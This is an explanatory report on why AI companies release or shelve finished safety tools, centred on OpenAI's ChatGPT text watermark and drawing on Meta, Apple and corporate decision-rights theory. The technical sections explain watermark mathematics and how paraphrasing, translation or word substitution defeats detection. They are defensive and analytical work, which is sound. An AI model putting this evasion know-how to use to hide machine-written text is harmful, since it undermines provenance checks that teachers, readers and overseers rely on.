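# How AI labs decide to ship or shelve finished safety mechanisms

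## What a finished safety mechanism is and how it reaches release

Some of the tools that artificial intelligence (AI) companies build to limit the harm AI does work in tests but never reach users. The best-known example is a text watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a matching detector can find. By August 2024, OpenAI had had one ready for its chatbot, ChatGPT, for about a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI did not announce a text watermark for ChatGPT users until October 2026, and it limited the watermark to the European Union, where the AI Act requires one, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

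A safety mechanism is a tool or product change meant to reduce harm from an AI system. This is close to what *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls risk mitigation, which covers measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. The paper excludes responses that leave the harm unchanged, such as accepting the risk or passing it to someone else, so parental controls would count but a liability clause in the terms of service would not. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports one such control, introduced in October 2026, which lets parents see the topics their children raise in the Meta AI app but not the conversations.

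A transparency tool lets outsiders learn something about an AI system or its output. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes one that the company opened to the public in May 2026. A person uploads an image, and the tool looks for signed metadata about the file's origin and for SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. If it finds neither, it gives no verdict, because someone may have stripped the signals out. Many tools are both transparency tools and safety mechanisms. A watermark detector, for example, makes deception harder by informing the reader.

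A safety tool is finished when its makers have built and tested it and only have to decide whether to release it. OpenAI's text watermark is the standard example, though people can dispute whether it was finished. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* reports that internal documents put the watermark's effectiveness at 99.9% when there was enough new text. But in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said it was still considering the method while researching alternatives, and listed ways to defeat it, such as rewording the text with another model.

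Both accounts can be true. A tool is unfinished if more engineering would plausibly remove its flaw. If the flaw is inherent in the technique, the company will face it on any release date and must weigh it when deciding whether to release the tool. By this test the watermark was finished in 2024, though a defender of OpenAI could fairly reply that looking for a better technique is also engineering.

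### The path to release

A safety mechanism typically goes through eight steps: proposal, build, offline tests, a live experiment, launch review, decision, choice of scope, and upkeep. Companies name and order these steps differently, and small changes skip some of them. OpenAI (2024) gives an unusually full account of much of this process for one tool, a classifier that recognises images from its generator DALL·E 3. OpenAI wrote this case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes guidance on synthetic media.

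A proposal for a safety mechanism identifies a harm and a remedy. OpenAI's staff began serious discussion of image provenance, or ways to trace where an image came from, in early 2023. The Trust & Safety team's goals included reducing harm from misleading and sexual images and at least matching what other companies had promised. Staff then compared three techniques. Metadata takes few resources to add and anyone can read it, but a screenshot removes it. OpenAI believed at the time that a motivated attacker could defeat watermarks. A classifier still works on screenshots and cropped images, but the public can't use it unless OpenAI grants access. OpenAI chose the classifier, and its DALL·E research team worked on it.

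A proposal can fail at this point without anyone rejecting it. A manager might agree that the idea is good but assign nobody to it, or move the engineers to another project halfway through the build. Such a project is unfinished, and the way it ended is hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of priorities.

Offline tests run the tool on stored examples, without involving users. For a detector, they mainly measure the detection rate and the false positive rate. The detection rate is the share of target items, such as marked texts or images from a certain generator, that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of all other items that it wrongly flags. In OpenAI's early tests, the image classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping, resizing and compression. By May 2024, OpenAI was reporting a detection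 rate of about 98% and a false positive rate below 0.5% on images not made by AI. The classifier wrongly flagged 5 to 10% of images from other companies' AI models.

Whether such numbers are good enough depends on a pass mark. If nobody has set one in advance, testing has no clear stopping point, because there is always another kind of edit to try.

The live experiment is usually an A/B test, in which the company gives the change to some users and compares them with users who don't have it. A separate detector can skip this step because it alters nothing in the product, but a watermark or a stricter filter changes what users receive, so the company will want to know whether they notice, complain or leave. A cheaper option is to survey users, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT users about watermarking in April 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal passage that the programmer Willison (2024) quotes.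 Both methods measure users' reactions much better than the benefit to people outside the product, such as a teacher who receives an essay or a reader who comes across a fake review. An unclear result can also prolong the experiment, during which most users go without the safeguard.

At launch review, lawyers, policy staff, security engineers, product managers and press officers from outside the team that built the mechanism look for problems. In the case study, for example, OpenAI's staff feared that journalists and policymakers would trust the classifier too much, and they had not settled who should have access. The company resolved to move cautiously until the benefits of a provenance method were significantly greater than the risk of over-confidence, but wrote that it was "an open question" how it would know when they were. The worry was reasonable, but a condition can hold a tool back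 indefinitely if nobody knows how to tell when it has been met.

The decision right is the recognised power to approve, refuse or delay a release. Delay takes the least effort, since an item can slip to the next meeting or another project can go first. For example, OpenAI reported in its August 2024 update that its teams had prioritised audio and visual provenance over text because they considered those media riskier. This ranking delayed the text watermark without any judgement on the watermark itself.

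The company then decides the scope of the release, which it can limit by region, product, user group or default setting. OpenAI announced the image classifier in October 2023 and had still not launched it when it wrote the case study. In May 2024 it invited applications from a first group of testers that included research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits. OpenAI released the public verification tool two years later. That tool checks for watermarks and metadata, and OpenAI says it builds on lessons from the classifier. A trial with a small group may lead to a wider release, but a tool can just as easily stop at the trial if nobody has set a date for the next stage.

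Detectors and watermarks need upkeep indefinitely. New models produce different text and images from old ones, and people learn to evade detectors. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) acknowledged that developers could retrain such a tool after successful attacks, but that it was unclear whether detection would keep an advantage in the long term. Engineers must also add watermarks to each new model, and if they stop, the protection gradually disappears without any announcement.

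### Five outcomes

A full release makes the tool available to all its intended users. Anthropic's marking of text from its chatbot, Claude, comes close. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 support marking from launch. The marks apply wherever the company offers Claude, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic adds watermark to Claude generated content* (2026). Marking was still to be added to older models.

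OpenAI's 2026 text watermark is a partial release. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that eligible users in the EU get marked text, business customers elsewhere who build on OpenAI's models can switch the marking on, and only researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves can use the detector. Readers without access to the detector therefore learn nothing from the mark.

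Shelving means leaving a finished tool unreleased, whether the lab explicitly refuses to release it or never decides. The result is the same for users, but it is easier to find out who was responsible for a refusal, because someone made that decision on a particular date.

Withdrawal means removing a tool after its release. OpenAI withdrew its classifier for AI-written text in July 2023, six months after launch, citing low accuracy. Outsiders had been able to try the classifier themselves, which they can almost never do with a shelved tool.

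The remaining outcome, which is easy to confuse with shelving, is that a company rejects a proposal before anyone builds anything. New Mexico's attorney general, who is suing Meta, obtained messages from March 2024 in which Meta staff wrote that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected creating parental controls for the company's chatbots. The messages appear in a Reuters story carried by DZRH News, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Meta calls the state's portrayal inaccurate. If the staff messages are accurate, there was no finished tool to shelve. The case would then be evidence about what Meta chose to build, which is still a serious matter, but not evidence that it withheld a working tool.

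A case's outcome can change. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would add parental controls early in 2026 (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*).

These outcomes all differ from withholding a model because it is dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues place deployment decisions under risk evaluation, the stage at which a developer judges whether a risk is acceptable, and treat mitigation as a separate stage. Withholding a model keeps the hazard away from the public, while withholding a safety mechanism usually leaves the product on sale without it. The two decisions can also interact. In 2024 OpenAI limited its custom voice model, Voice Engine, which already had an audio watermark, to a small research preview. In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters until an updated version with parental controls was ready, according to a company statement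 in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

### The main cases and the limits of the record

Three of the cases in the table come from companies that develop AI models. The Facebook and Apple cases, which concern a social network and a photo service, are included for comparison because the companies faced the same kind of choice. The Facebook documents also show that choice in unusual detail.

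| Case | What existed | How finished it was | Outcome | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text watermark (AI lab) | A watermark for ChatGPT's text, with a detector | Ready for about a year by August 2024, according to press reports | Shelved; partial release of a text watermark from October 2026 | Leaked documents and unnamed insiders, through the press; company statements |
| OpenAI's 2023 text classifier (AI lab) | A public detector for AI-written text | Launched in January 2023 with stated weaknesses | Withdrawn in July 2023 | Company statements |
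| Meta's chatbot parental controls (AI lab) | A proposal from staff | Apparently not built in March 2024 | Refused, according to staff messages; Meta announced controls in October 2025 | Court filing, which Meta disputes; company statements |
| Facebook's ranking and reporting cases (comparison) | Changes to the ranking of posts and to reporting | Differs by case; some ranking changes had gone through live tests | Mixed, including narrowed releases | Leaked internal documents; press reports |
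| Apple's photo scanning (comparison) | A system to match photos bound for Apple's cloud storage against known child abuse images | Designed and announced in August 2021, never switched on for users | Shelved; Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 | Company statements; published technical documents |

The watermark has two entries under "outcome" because they cover different times and possibly different tools. OpenAI's 2026 system, textGrain, may not be the method that was ready in 2024.

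The table is not a representative sample of what companies do with their safeguards, because each case came to light through a leak, a lawsuit or a company's own statement. Employees leak what troubles them. Lawyers file the documents that help their side, and Meta's spokesman accused New Mexico of such "cherry-picking". The documents that the state cited include no message or memo by Zuckerberg himself. Companies choose what to explain and when. OpenAI's case study mentions that the company hired a researcher for text watermarking in 2022 but not that a watermark was ready, although by the Wall Street Journal's chronology it probably was by the time of the study. The omission may be innocent, since the study was about images. But the update in which OpenAI discussed its watermark's strengths and weaknesses is dated 4 August 2024, the same day as The Decoder's article on the leak.

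Several articles about a case can also come from a single source. Infosecurity Magazine, The Decoder and Willison all repeat the same Wall Street Journal report about the watermark, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond that report.

Failures are over-represented among the known cases, because a filter that passes through review in three weeks and works gets no press coverage, and its users may never know it exists. But an unknown number of shelved tools have never come to light either, and recent ones have had the least time to do so. Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often finished tools are shelved, because neither the number finished nor the number shelved is public. Four shelved tools would look the same to an outsider whether they came from eight finished ones, which would suggest a habit, or from eight hundred, which would suggest a rare exception.

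## Technical reasons for holding a tool back

Every detector makes mistakes, so a company that holds one back can always name a technical reason. Whether that reason is good enough depends on how large the weakness is and what people would use the tool for. Outsiders can assess much of this for text watermarks, because the scientist who designed an early scheme at OpenAI explained the mathematics in public, and OpenAI has published test results for the watermark it released in 2026.

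### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the company's server draws one at random according to those probabilities. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who went on leave to OpenAI in 2022, designed a watermark that changes only how the server draws the token. He outlined the idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022) and gave the exact rule in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023).

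The scheme replaces true randomness with pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a secret key and which look random to anyone without the key. It works as follows:

1. For each candidate token, the server feeds the key, the candidate and the few tokens before it into a pseudorandom function, which returns a number r between 0 and 1. Aaronson was using runs of five tokens at the time of the interview.
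2. The server raises each r to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that token, and picks the token with the largest result.
3. Later, the detector recalculates r for every run of five tokens in a text and adds up ln(1/(1−r)). An unusually high total means that the text probably carries the mark.

The exponent in the second step keeps unlikely tokens rare. Suppose two candidates both have an r of 0.9, and the model gave the first a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.1. Their results are 0.9², or 0.81, and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The unlikely token can win only if its r is very close to 1.

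Choosing the token with the largest r^(1/p) selects each token with exactly the probability p that the model assigned it. If r is uniformly random, then −ln(r)/p behaves like a random waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p, and the largest r^(1/p) corresponds to the shortest wait. The chance that a particular event comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. These rates are probabilities that add up to 1, so each token comes first with probability p.

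A reader without the key therefore can't tell marked text from ordinary output, and the mark doesn't make any single answer worse. Companies that have since released watermarks report much the same. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method with no practical effect on the quality or content of the output. So concern about quality is not a good reason to hold a watermark back. Under the basic rule, however, the key and the preceding text completely determine the next token, so a user who asks the same question twice could get the same answer. Aaronson's remedy was to mix in some true randomness, which weakens the mark.

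### Why short or predictable text carries little signal

In unmarked text, the detector's r values are random numbers, and each term of its sum averages 1. Over 100 tokens the total will be about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. In marked text the terms average higher, by an amount that depends on how much choice the model had. If it was choosing between two equally likely tokens, the average term is 1.5, and with four it is about 2.1. If only one token was possible, the average is 1, the same as in unmarked text.

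A marked passage with 100 two-way choices would score about 150. A detector that flags anything above 125 would catch about 99% of these passages and wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages of the same length. With only 25 choices, the threshold would have to be about 38 to keep the same false positive rate. Marked passages of that length would average 37.5, so the detector would miss about half of them.

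At many steps in real text, only one word is likely to come next. Aaronson's example is "The ball rolls down the", after which the model gives "hill" a probability above 99%. That word adds less than 0.01 to the expected total. A list of the first 200 prime numbers leaves even less choice, because every correct answer contains the same numbers and only the spacing or formatting can vary.

Entropy is the usual measure of how much freedom a model has in choosing each token. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when it is certain of one. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens a watermark detector needs grows in proportion to log(1/α)/δ², where δ is the average entropy per token and α is the chance of error that the detector's operator will accept. δ is squared because the signal grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random noise grows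 only with the square root of the length. Text with half the entropy per token must therefore be four times as long. Reducing the chance of error from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only about three times as much text.

Editing weakens the signal in a similar way. Each token belongs to five overlapping runs, so changing one token spoils up to five terms of the sum. If someone changes 10% of the tokens at random, about 59% of the runs survive, and the detector would need nearly three times as much text to regain its original confidence. If they change 25%, about 24% survive, and it would need about 18 times as much. Shorter runs would survive editing better but would make the mark easier to notice, because the model would keep favouring the same words. Rearranging whole sentences does little damage because most runs stay intact.

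### Which scheme OpenAI built

OpenAI has not disclosed whether the tool it shelved in 2024 used Aaronson's rule. Its August 2024 update gives only the method's accuracy and the kinds of editing it withstood. Circumstantial evidence suggests that the tool used his rule or a close variant. An OpenAI engineer, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had built a working prototype by November 2022, and Aaronson later wrote in *Theory and AI Alignment* that OpenAI "never deployed my method". But OpenAI had plenty of time to change the method before it finished the tool.

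The watermark that OpenAI released in October 2026, textGrain, does not appear to use Aaronson's rule in its published form. 樊 (2026) interviewed Xiang Li, the first author of the textGrain paper, for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a report in the newspaper China Science Daily. Li gave the example of a model equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the keys would raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half would lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the odds are still even, as they are under Aaronson's rule. With any one key, though, the choice of word remains partly random, whereas Aaronson's basic rule would determine it completely.

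This difference can be measured in bits of entropy. An even choice between two words contains 1 bit, and a 70/30 choice contains about 0.88, so the mark in Li's example removes about 0.12 bits. Aaronson's basic rule would remove the whole bit. According to 樊, textGrain's advance is to measure this loss as entropy and keep it within a set limit. A higher limit gives a stronger mark but less varied answers. 樊 also reports that OpenAI found no practically meaningful loss of performance when it benchmarked its Astra model with the watermark on.

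### What textGrain can detect

OpenAI published detection rates for a target false positive rate of 1%. With psychology text, the detector caught about 80% of marked 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of marked 400-token passages (roughly 300 words), according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", as the theory predicts for text with little freedom in its wording, but OpenAI's page gives no percentage in its text.

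樊 reports that detection in 400-token passages fell from 92% to 66% after the testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% after they replaced 25%. One would expect roughly this decline from a scheme that scores short runs of tokens. OpenAI cautioned that strong results under ideal conditions do not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use.

These figures look much worse than the 99.9% effectiveness that OpenAI claimed for the earlier tool in internal documents. That claim held only when ChatGPT had produced enough new text, and press reports don't give the passage length, subject or false positive rate. Detection improves with length, so the two sets of figures may be compatible. If textGrain's results improved with length as fast as the theory implies, it would detect 99.9% of unedited psychology passages at about 750 tokens. At the slower rate of improvement between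 the two results OpenAI published, it would need about 1,000. These are rough extrapolations, but the 99.9% figure could be for a long essay, compared with a couple of paragraphs for the 80% figure.

Search Engine Journal reports that the internal documents described the earlier tool as resistant to simple paraphrasing, and OpenAI made a similar claim in its August 2024 update. These claims are hard to reconcile with a tool that loses more than a quarter of its detections when 10% of the words are changed. The earlier tests may have used longer texts or lighter edits, or the earlier tool may have resisted editing better, but outsiders can't tell which without the test conditions.

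### What a flag is worth

A teacher with a flagged essay wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. That depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, the share of all essays that carry a watermark.

If 100 of 1,000 essays are marked, a detector with an 80% detection rate flags 80 of them. With a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 9 of the 900 unmarked essays, so about 90% of its flags are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays are marked, the same detector flags 8 essays correctly and about 10 wrongly, so more than half of the students it flags are innocent. The next table adds the case in which students have changed a quarter of the words, using the 17% detection rate for 400-token passages.

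| Marked essays in 1,000 | Editing | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | None | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 100 | A quarter of the words | 17 | 9 | 65% |
| 10 | A quarter of the words | 2 | 10 | 15% |

A school that punishes students because of a single flag would therefore do real harm in some of these cases. The same flag could still help a website choose which product reviews to check more closely, since a wrong flag there takes up only a few minutes of a moderator's time.

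In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that its text watermark had a low false positive rate but would still produce many false positives if people applied it to large volumes of text. A 1% rate, for example, would mean 10,000 wrong flags for every million unmarked texts. OpenAI contrasted the watermark with cryptographically signed metadata, which produces no false positives.

However, the operator sets the false positive rate by choosing how high a score must be before the detector reports a mark. In Aaronson's scheme, the operator can calculate how often unmarked text will reach that score. A higher threshold misses more marked text, especially short passages, but longer texts can make up for this at the modest rate given by the theorem. The total number of false positives is therefore a good reason not to report verdicts on short passages, but a much weaker reason to withhold the tool altogether.

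### Evasion, stigma and privacy

OpenAI's main technical objection to text watermarking in August 2024 was that evasion was "trivial" for bad actors, who could translate the text or have another model reword it. Aaronson had acknowledged similar weaknesses since 2022. He conceded in his lecture that paraphrasing by another AI would defeat the watermark, and he told AXRP that he didn't know how to defend against translation. A watermark that survived both would have to be in the ideas or style of a text, and Aaronson doubted whether anyone would want a model tied to one way of writing.

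Evasion makes a watermark less useful, but how much less depends on who is producing the text. A well-run propaganda operation would presumably remove the mark, but a student pasting in an answer might not. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people would edit heavily enough to escape detection, and a trial release would have been one way to find out.

An easily evaded mark could also do harm, because readers might treat its absence as proof that a person wrote the text. OpenAI's image verification tool deals with this by giving no verdict when it finds nothing, and a text detector could do the same.

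The second objection concerned fairness. OpenAI wrote that its research suggested the watermark could disproportionately affect some groups, for example by stigmatising AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. This is different from a well-known failing of classifiers, which are detectors that guess from a text's style whether AI wrote it. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English writers, probably because people writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions, and classifiers associate predictable wording with AI.

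A watermark detector checks for a pattern that depends on a secret key rather than judging style, so someone who writes without AI is no more likely to match it in a second language than in a first. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about one of those 91 essays, compared with about 56 for the classifiers. The classifier results are therefore not evidence that a watermark would have the same bias.

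A watermark can mislead even when it correctly flags a text. If a student wrote an essay in clumsy English and asked ChatGPT to polish it, the polished version would carry a mark, just as an essay written entirely by ChatGPT would. Li told 樊 that the watermark can't show how much of a text came from the AI and how much from a person. In *Watermarks are not the solution*, Earp (2026) argues that even perfect detection might correlate poorly with how much a human author contributed intellectually. If non-native writers use AI for polishing more than others do, they will face more of the suspicion.

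This concern is serious, but it is not clear that shelving the watermark helps non-native writers. Universities that want a detector can buy a classifier, and the classifiers in Goldbach's example flag the work of non-native writers who have not used AI. But a university that wanted to catch all AI use would probably have kept its classifier even if OpenAI had released the watermark, because Digital Trends notes that the tool could not detect text from competing models such as Gemini or Claude. OpenAI did not publish the research behind its concern, so it is hard to judge how strong the argument is.

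Privacy is a weak objection to this kind of watermark, and OpenAI did not list it among the risks in 2024. The textGrain detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI mark, and does not identify the user or reveal prompts or conversations. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's watermark likewise encodes no customer identity or conversation data. Aaronson preferred a watermark partly because the obvious alternative, storing everything OpenAI's models write and searching the archive on request, was worse for privacy. With an archive, it would be hard to answer questions about one text without revealing how other people had been using the model. A watermark still reveals that someone used AI, which that person may have good reason to keep private, and this will happen more often if more people can use the detector.

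Open access to the detector also causes technical problems. If OpenAI published the key, anyone could check a text without relying on the company. They could also keep editing a text until the detector stopped flagging it, or write something offensive with the mark in it and blame OpenAI. Aaronson said in 2023 that he did not know how to build a watermark that anyone could check but only the developer could insert. This is a good argument for keeping the key secret and limiting who can use the detector, but the company can do both and still watermark its text.

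### The classifier that OpenAI released

In January 2023, OpenAI released a public classifier for AI-written text, which it withdrew that July. At launch, the company reported that the classifier identified 26% of AI-written texts as likely AI-written and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. It needed at least 1,000 characters of text, and OpenAI warned people not to rely on it as their main basis for a decision.

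If the classifier had checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, it would have flagged 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the human ones. About a quarter of its flags would have been right, compared with 90% for textGrain on unedited text. So OpenAI released a much less accurate detector than the one it later held back.

OpenAI's decision to release its classifier but hold back its text watermark can reasonably be defended, even though it looks inconsistent. The classifier came first, and a company that has seen a weak detector fail in public may well be more careful with the next one. The classifier was also easier to withdraw, because taking down a web page prevents further errors, while text that is already watermarked stays watermarked.

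OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for treating the two tools differently. The classifier was a separate page that left ChatGPT unchanged, whereas the watermark would have made ChatGPT's text easier to detect. Aaronson wrote that OpenAI worried, among other things, about losing customers to a competing model. Low accuracy explains why OpenAI withdrew the classifier, but it can't fully explain why the company held back the watermark, which was more accurate.

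### Apple's photo scanning

Apple's plan to scan photos shows that a company can have good reason to drop a tool even when its stated error rate is tiny. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple would learn nothing about the matches until an account had about 30 of them, and its staff would then review the images before reporting the account to the authorities. By requiring so many matches, Apple aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion per year.

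The same principle could make a text watermark safer to use. A university could act only when the detector flags several essays by the same student. If errors were independent, a detector with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging one essay would have a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging two.

Within weeks of Apple's announcement, outside researchers had extracted a version of the fingerprinting software and made unrelated images whose fingerprints matched. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such images. Better engineering might well have solved that problem. Privacy advocates had a deeper objection: a phone able to search for one list of images could search for any other. A government might order Apple to look for political material, and no improvement in accuracy would prevent this. Apple said it would refuse such demands,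 but its critics doubted it always could.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021, saying it would collect input and make improvements, and dropped it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new vulnerabilities to exploit and could lead to wider surveillance. Child safety groups disagreed strongly, and abuse images that the system would have found stayed in people's accounts. Because Apple had published the design before release, both sides could argue about how the system worked, whereas OpenAI's critics in 2024 had only a leaked percentage and a few paragraphs from the company.

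### Telling a justified hold from a convenient one

Outsiders can rarely see a company's motives. They can, however, ask four questions about the reasons it gives.

Some reasons for holding a tool back can be measured. Evasion and false positives can, and OpenAI's 2026 figures are an example. The stigma argument could also be tested, for instance by comparing how teachers treat flagged essays from native and non-native writers, but OpenAI referred to its research without giving results. Other good reasons can't be measured. For example, no experiment could have shown whether a government would misuse Apple's system ten years later. In such cases, the company should at least explain its argument in enough detail for others to challenge it.

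OpenAI and Apple each held a tool back without stating what result would lead to its release. In August 2024 OpenAI said only that it was still researching alternatives to its text watermark, and in September 2021 Apple promised only improvements. A usable release condition might be that the detector must catch 90% of unedited 300-word passages while wrongly flagging fewer than one in 1,000. If OpenAI's watermark failed such a test, the decision to hold it back would be easy to defend.

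A lab that holds a tool back to look for alternatives also needs to decide when to stop looking. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) sorts the available techniques into five groups, including watermarking, so there were other options to study. But the technique OpenAI released for text in October 2026 was a watermark.

**Did the company consider a partial release?** Most of the objections to OpenAI's watermark concern what people would do with the detector. OpenAI could have watermarked the text and given the detector only to researchers, much as it invited selected testers to try its image classifier in May 2024. It did roughly this with textGrain two years later. OpenAI did not explain in its August 2024 update why it had not already done so. Apple released a less intrusive feature separately in December 2021. The feature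 warns children about nude images in their messages, and it analyzes the images on the phone without reporting to Apple.

OpenAI has released other detection tools despite their imperfect accuracy. It opened its image checker to the public, though it acknowledges that "No detection method is foolproof". According to OpenAI's *Content provenance* documentation, developers can check images and audio directly but must apply for access to check text. The classifier that OpenAI released in 2023 had a much higher false positive rate than any it has reported for a watermark.

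OpenAI can fairly reply that text calls for more caution than images, because people can rewrite text far more easily than they can alter an image, and because a wrong flag can lead to a charge of cheating. But the weaknesses it named in 2024, though real, did not make a limited release impossible, since textGrain has the same two and OpenAI released it once EU law required marking.

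## Who has the power to release or refuse a safeguard

OpenAI could have given its watermark a limited release despite the watermark's weaknesses. Outsiders know little about who at the company had the authority to decide this, but AI companies have published rules about who approves their models. Three economics papers that predate these companies help explain what such rules can and can't achieve.

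### The economics of decision rights

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps. Someone proposes a course of action, someone ratifies it, someone carries it out, and someone monitors the results and rewards or penalises the people responsible. Fama and Jensen call proposing and carrying out "decision management", and ratifying and monitoring "decision control".

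Fama and Jensen wanted to explain why people entrust money to companies whose managers own little of the business. A manager who doesn't bear the losses may pursue projects that mainly benefit the manager. They argue that such companies survive by giving management and control to different people. Managers propose and carry out projects, while a board of directors ratifies the most important ones and can dismiss the managers. A shopkeeper can safely both manage and control the shop, because the shopkeeper bears the losses from any mistakes.

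By this reasoning, engineers who have spent two years on a watermark should not be able to approve it alone, and a product team that might lose users because of it should not be able to refuse it alone. But the theory was designed to protect shareholders. Many of the people a watermark would help, such as teachers and readers of product reviews, own no shares in the company, so a board could serve its shareholders well and still reject the watermark.

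*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) examines where in an organisation a decision right should sit. Some knowledge, such as a price or a detection rate, is easy to pass on, while an engineer's sense of how a detector will fail on text that a person and a model wrote together is hard to pass on. A company can either send the knowledge to the person with the right to decide or give the right to the person with the knowledge. Moving the right down the hierarchy reduces mistakes made out of ignorance but increases the harm from subordinates pursuing their own aims. The right should sit where the combined harm from these two problems is smallest.

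This is hard to apply to a safeguard because the relevant knowledge is spread across teams. Engineers know how the tool fails, the growth team knows how users react, and lawyers know what the company might be liable for. The lowest-ranking person they all report to is often the chief executive. That may be why decisions about even small safeguards reach the chief executive, and why they then have to compete with everything else for that person's attention.

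Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) deals with that shortage of attention. Formal authority is the right to decide on paper, and real authority is effective control over what is decided. In their model, a superior and a subordinate can each investigate a set of possible projects. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so nobody wants to pick one blindly. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. There are three possible results:

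- The superior learns enough and picks her own favourite. The probability is E.
- Only the subordinate learns enough, and the superior accepts his recommendation. The probability is (1−E)e.
- Neither learns enough, and nothing happens. The probability is (1−E)(1−e).

If E is 0.2 and e is 0.7, the superior makes a real choice 20% of the time, the subordinate in effect decides 56% of the time, and nothing happens in the remaining 24%. The superior has all the formal authority in all three cases. She accepts the subordinate's recommendation because their interests overlap enough that she prefers his favourite project to no project. She would ignore his recommendation if she thought their interests were entirely different.

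The probabilities depend on how hard each person works. If the subordinate gains b from getting his favourite project, an extra unit of e is worth (1−E)b to him, since his work only matters when the superior hasn't made up her own mind. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 halves that reward, from 0.8b to 0.4b, so he investigates less. A superior who looks closely at everything therefore gains control, but her subordinate shows less initiative.

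Under this model, safeguards may stall even when nobody opposes them. Many people at an AI company gain from investigating a new AI model thoroughly enough to launch it, but fewer gain from doing the same for a watermark. If e falls from 0.7 to 0.25 while E stays at 0.2, the chance that nothing happens, which for a safeguard means it isn't released, rises from 24% to 60%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured E or e inside an AI company.

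### Who approves a model at OpenAI

AI companies' clearest public statements about decision rights are their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the following process.

At OpenAI, staff test a model for dangerous capabilities and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. If the model reaches a danger threshold, the group also receives a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more restricted launch. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk.

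The advisory group has no veto, and OpenAI's leadership can decide without it. In OpenAI's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any decision the group has to make. The group may still have a good deal of real authority, because a chief executive with no time to study the evidence will often follow its recommendation, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. But it would probably lose that influence when leadership cares most about the outcome and studies the evidence itself.

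The first independent control is OpenAI's board, which can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership. When the board created the committee in May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). Altman therefore sat on a committee meant to advise the board on decisions he managed, the arrangement Fama and Jensen warn against. Later that year OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee and the full board can delay a launch.

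When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave the committee firmer backing. Under those agreements, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. But it still depends on management for most of its information. Directors who meet occasionally have a low E, Aghion and Tirole's symbol for the probability that the person with formal authority is informed about the options, however strong their formal powers.

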